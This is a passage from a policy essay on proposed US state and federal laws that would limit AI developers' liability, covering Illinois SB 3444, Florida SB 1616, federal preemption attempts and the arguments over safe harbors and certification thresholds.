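Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, applies only to developers of the most advanced AI models and only to "critical harms". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer could also qualify for immunity by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making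 a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

Oddly, this design would let families sue as usual if a careless developer's model caused an accident that killed 99 people, but would make the developer immune if the accident killed 100. The bill would not affect the patient with the missed bleed, since hers is a single injury.

OpenAI supported the bill. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. The state senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted a law that requires the largest AI developers to have an outside audit every year, starting in 2028. The law doesn't shield them from injury suits or give injured people a new right to sue. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that only state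 officials can enforce it.

Florida Senator Tom Leek introduced SB 1616 in response to cases like *Benavides v. Tesla*. The bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances. It stalled in the Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, though Leek could file it again, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese account of Electrek's reporting. The reported terms do not require carmakers to meet a specific crash rate.

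In July, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, and his counterparts in Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the *Benavides* verdict or reduce the $200 million in punitive damages, arguing in part that large awards discourage useful innovation. About three weeks earlier, Uthmeier's fundraising committee had received $25,000 from a political committee linked to a firm that lobbies for Tesla. The reporter who noticed the timing cautioned that the firm has many clients and that nobody can say the money came from Tesla.

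### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A federal law could make all these state bills irrelevant. In 2025, a provision in the federal budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI, including its "design, performance, liability, and documentation", according to PYMNTS. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Narrower proposals followed. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In July one of its sponsors, Representative Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). In September three senators were negotiating a bill that would override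 state AI laws and require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, but they had not published a text (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)).

Whether such a law would affect the patient's claim depends on its wording. Negligence and product liability law apply to ladders as well as software, so they do not obviously "target" AI development. But in *Riegel*, the balloon catheter case, the Supreme Court treated a damages award as a state requirement, so an AI company could argue that a verdict against its design is a state rule about AI. Congress could prevent this dispute by including a saving clause like the one for vehicles.

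In October, by contrast, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### The argument over safe harbors

Supporters mainly want predictability. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from Senator Lummis' office, argues that developers face a patchwork of state rules that discourages investment, even when trained professionals use their products responsibly. A developer can check before launch whether it has published a model card, but it can't predict what a jury in another state will think of its design five years later.

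Supporters also argue that a safe harbor can encourage better safety practices. A group of academics and other AI experts supported SB 813 because independent assessors could revise their standards faster than a government agency could. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* urged lawmakers not to settle too early what the rules should be or who should certify that companies are acting in good faith. *Reason* magazine's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) attacked the opposite approach, arguing that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Hawley answered that people should be able to sue AI companies just as parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*).

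The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members bring injury suits, responded to the SB 813 proposal by arguing that courts can already give a company credit for meeting a good standard. They said a safe harbor therefore makes a difference only when the standard is bad. They are mostly right, but they overlook the cost of a trial to a company that would have won it.

Technology trade groups opposed the first version too, although it would have protected their members. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague, and TechNet objected that the certifiers would not include people from industry. A safe harbor is supposed to provide predictability, and it provides little if its conditions are unclear.

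A numerical threshold would be clearer, but it could become outdated. Suppose a 2027 statute protected any scan reader that found 95 percent of bleeds, and by 2030 the best programs found 99 percent. A program still at 95 percent would miss five bleeds in 100, four of which the best programs would have caught. Those four patients would have strong claims under the risk-utility test, but the statute would bar them. The Judiciary Committee analysis similarly predicted that certification would lead companies to do the minimum and stop looking for new risks.

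Companies could also game the test. Suppose a certifier requires the software to find at least 950 of 1,000 bleeds, and the program's true sensitivity is 94 percent. The program has about a 10 percent chance of passing by luck. If the maker can try ten certifiers, each with its own scans, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 65 percent. Requiring 962 correct results, so that the lower one-sided confidence bound exceeds 95 percent, would reduce the 65 percent chance to about 1 percent. The statute would also have to make companies disclose failed attempts.

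The hardest objection is that some injured people couldn't recover their losses. Under the first version of SB 813, the patient might have had no claim against either the maker or the hospital. Under the RISE Act, she could still sue the hospital but might recover less. In a state where juries can assign fault to an immune company and each defendant pays only its own share, if she lost $1 million and the jury assigned 60 percent of the fault to the maker, she would get only $400,000 from the hospital.

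When Congress limited lawsuits over childhood vaccines in 1986, it also set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured children without requiring proof of fault. Neither the RISE Act nor the original SB 813 included anything similar.
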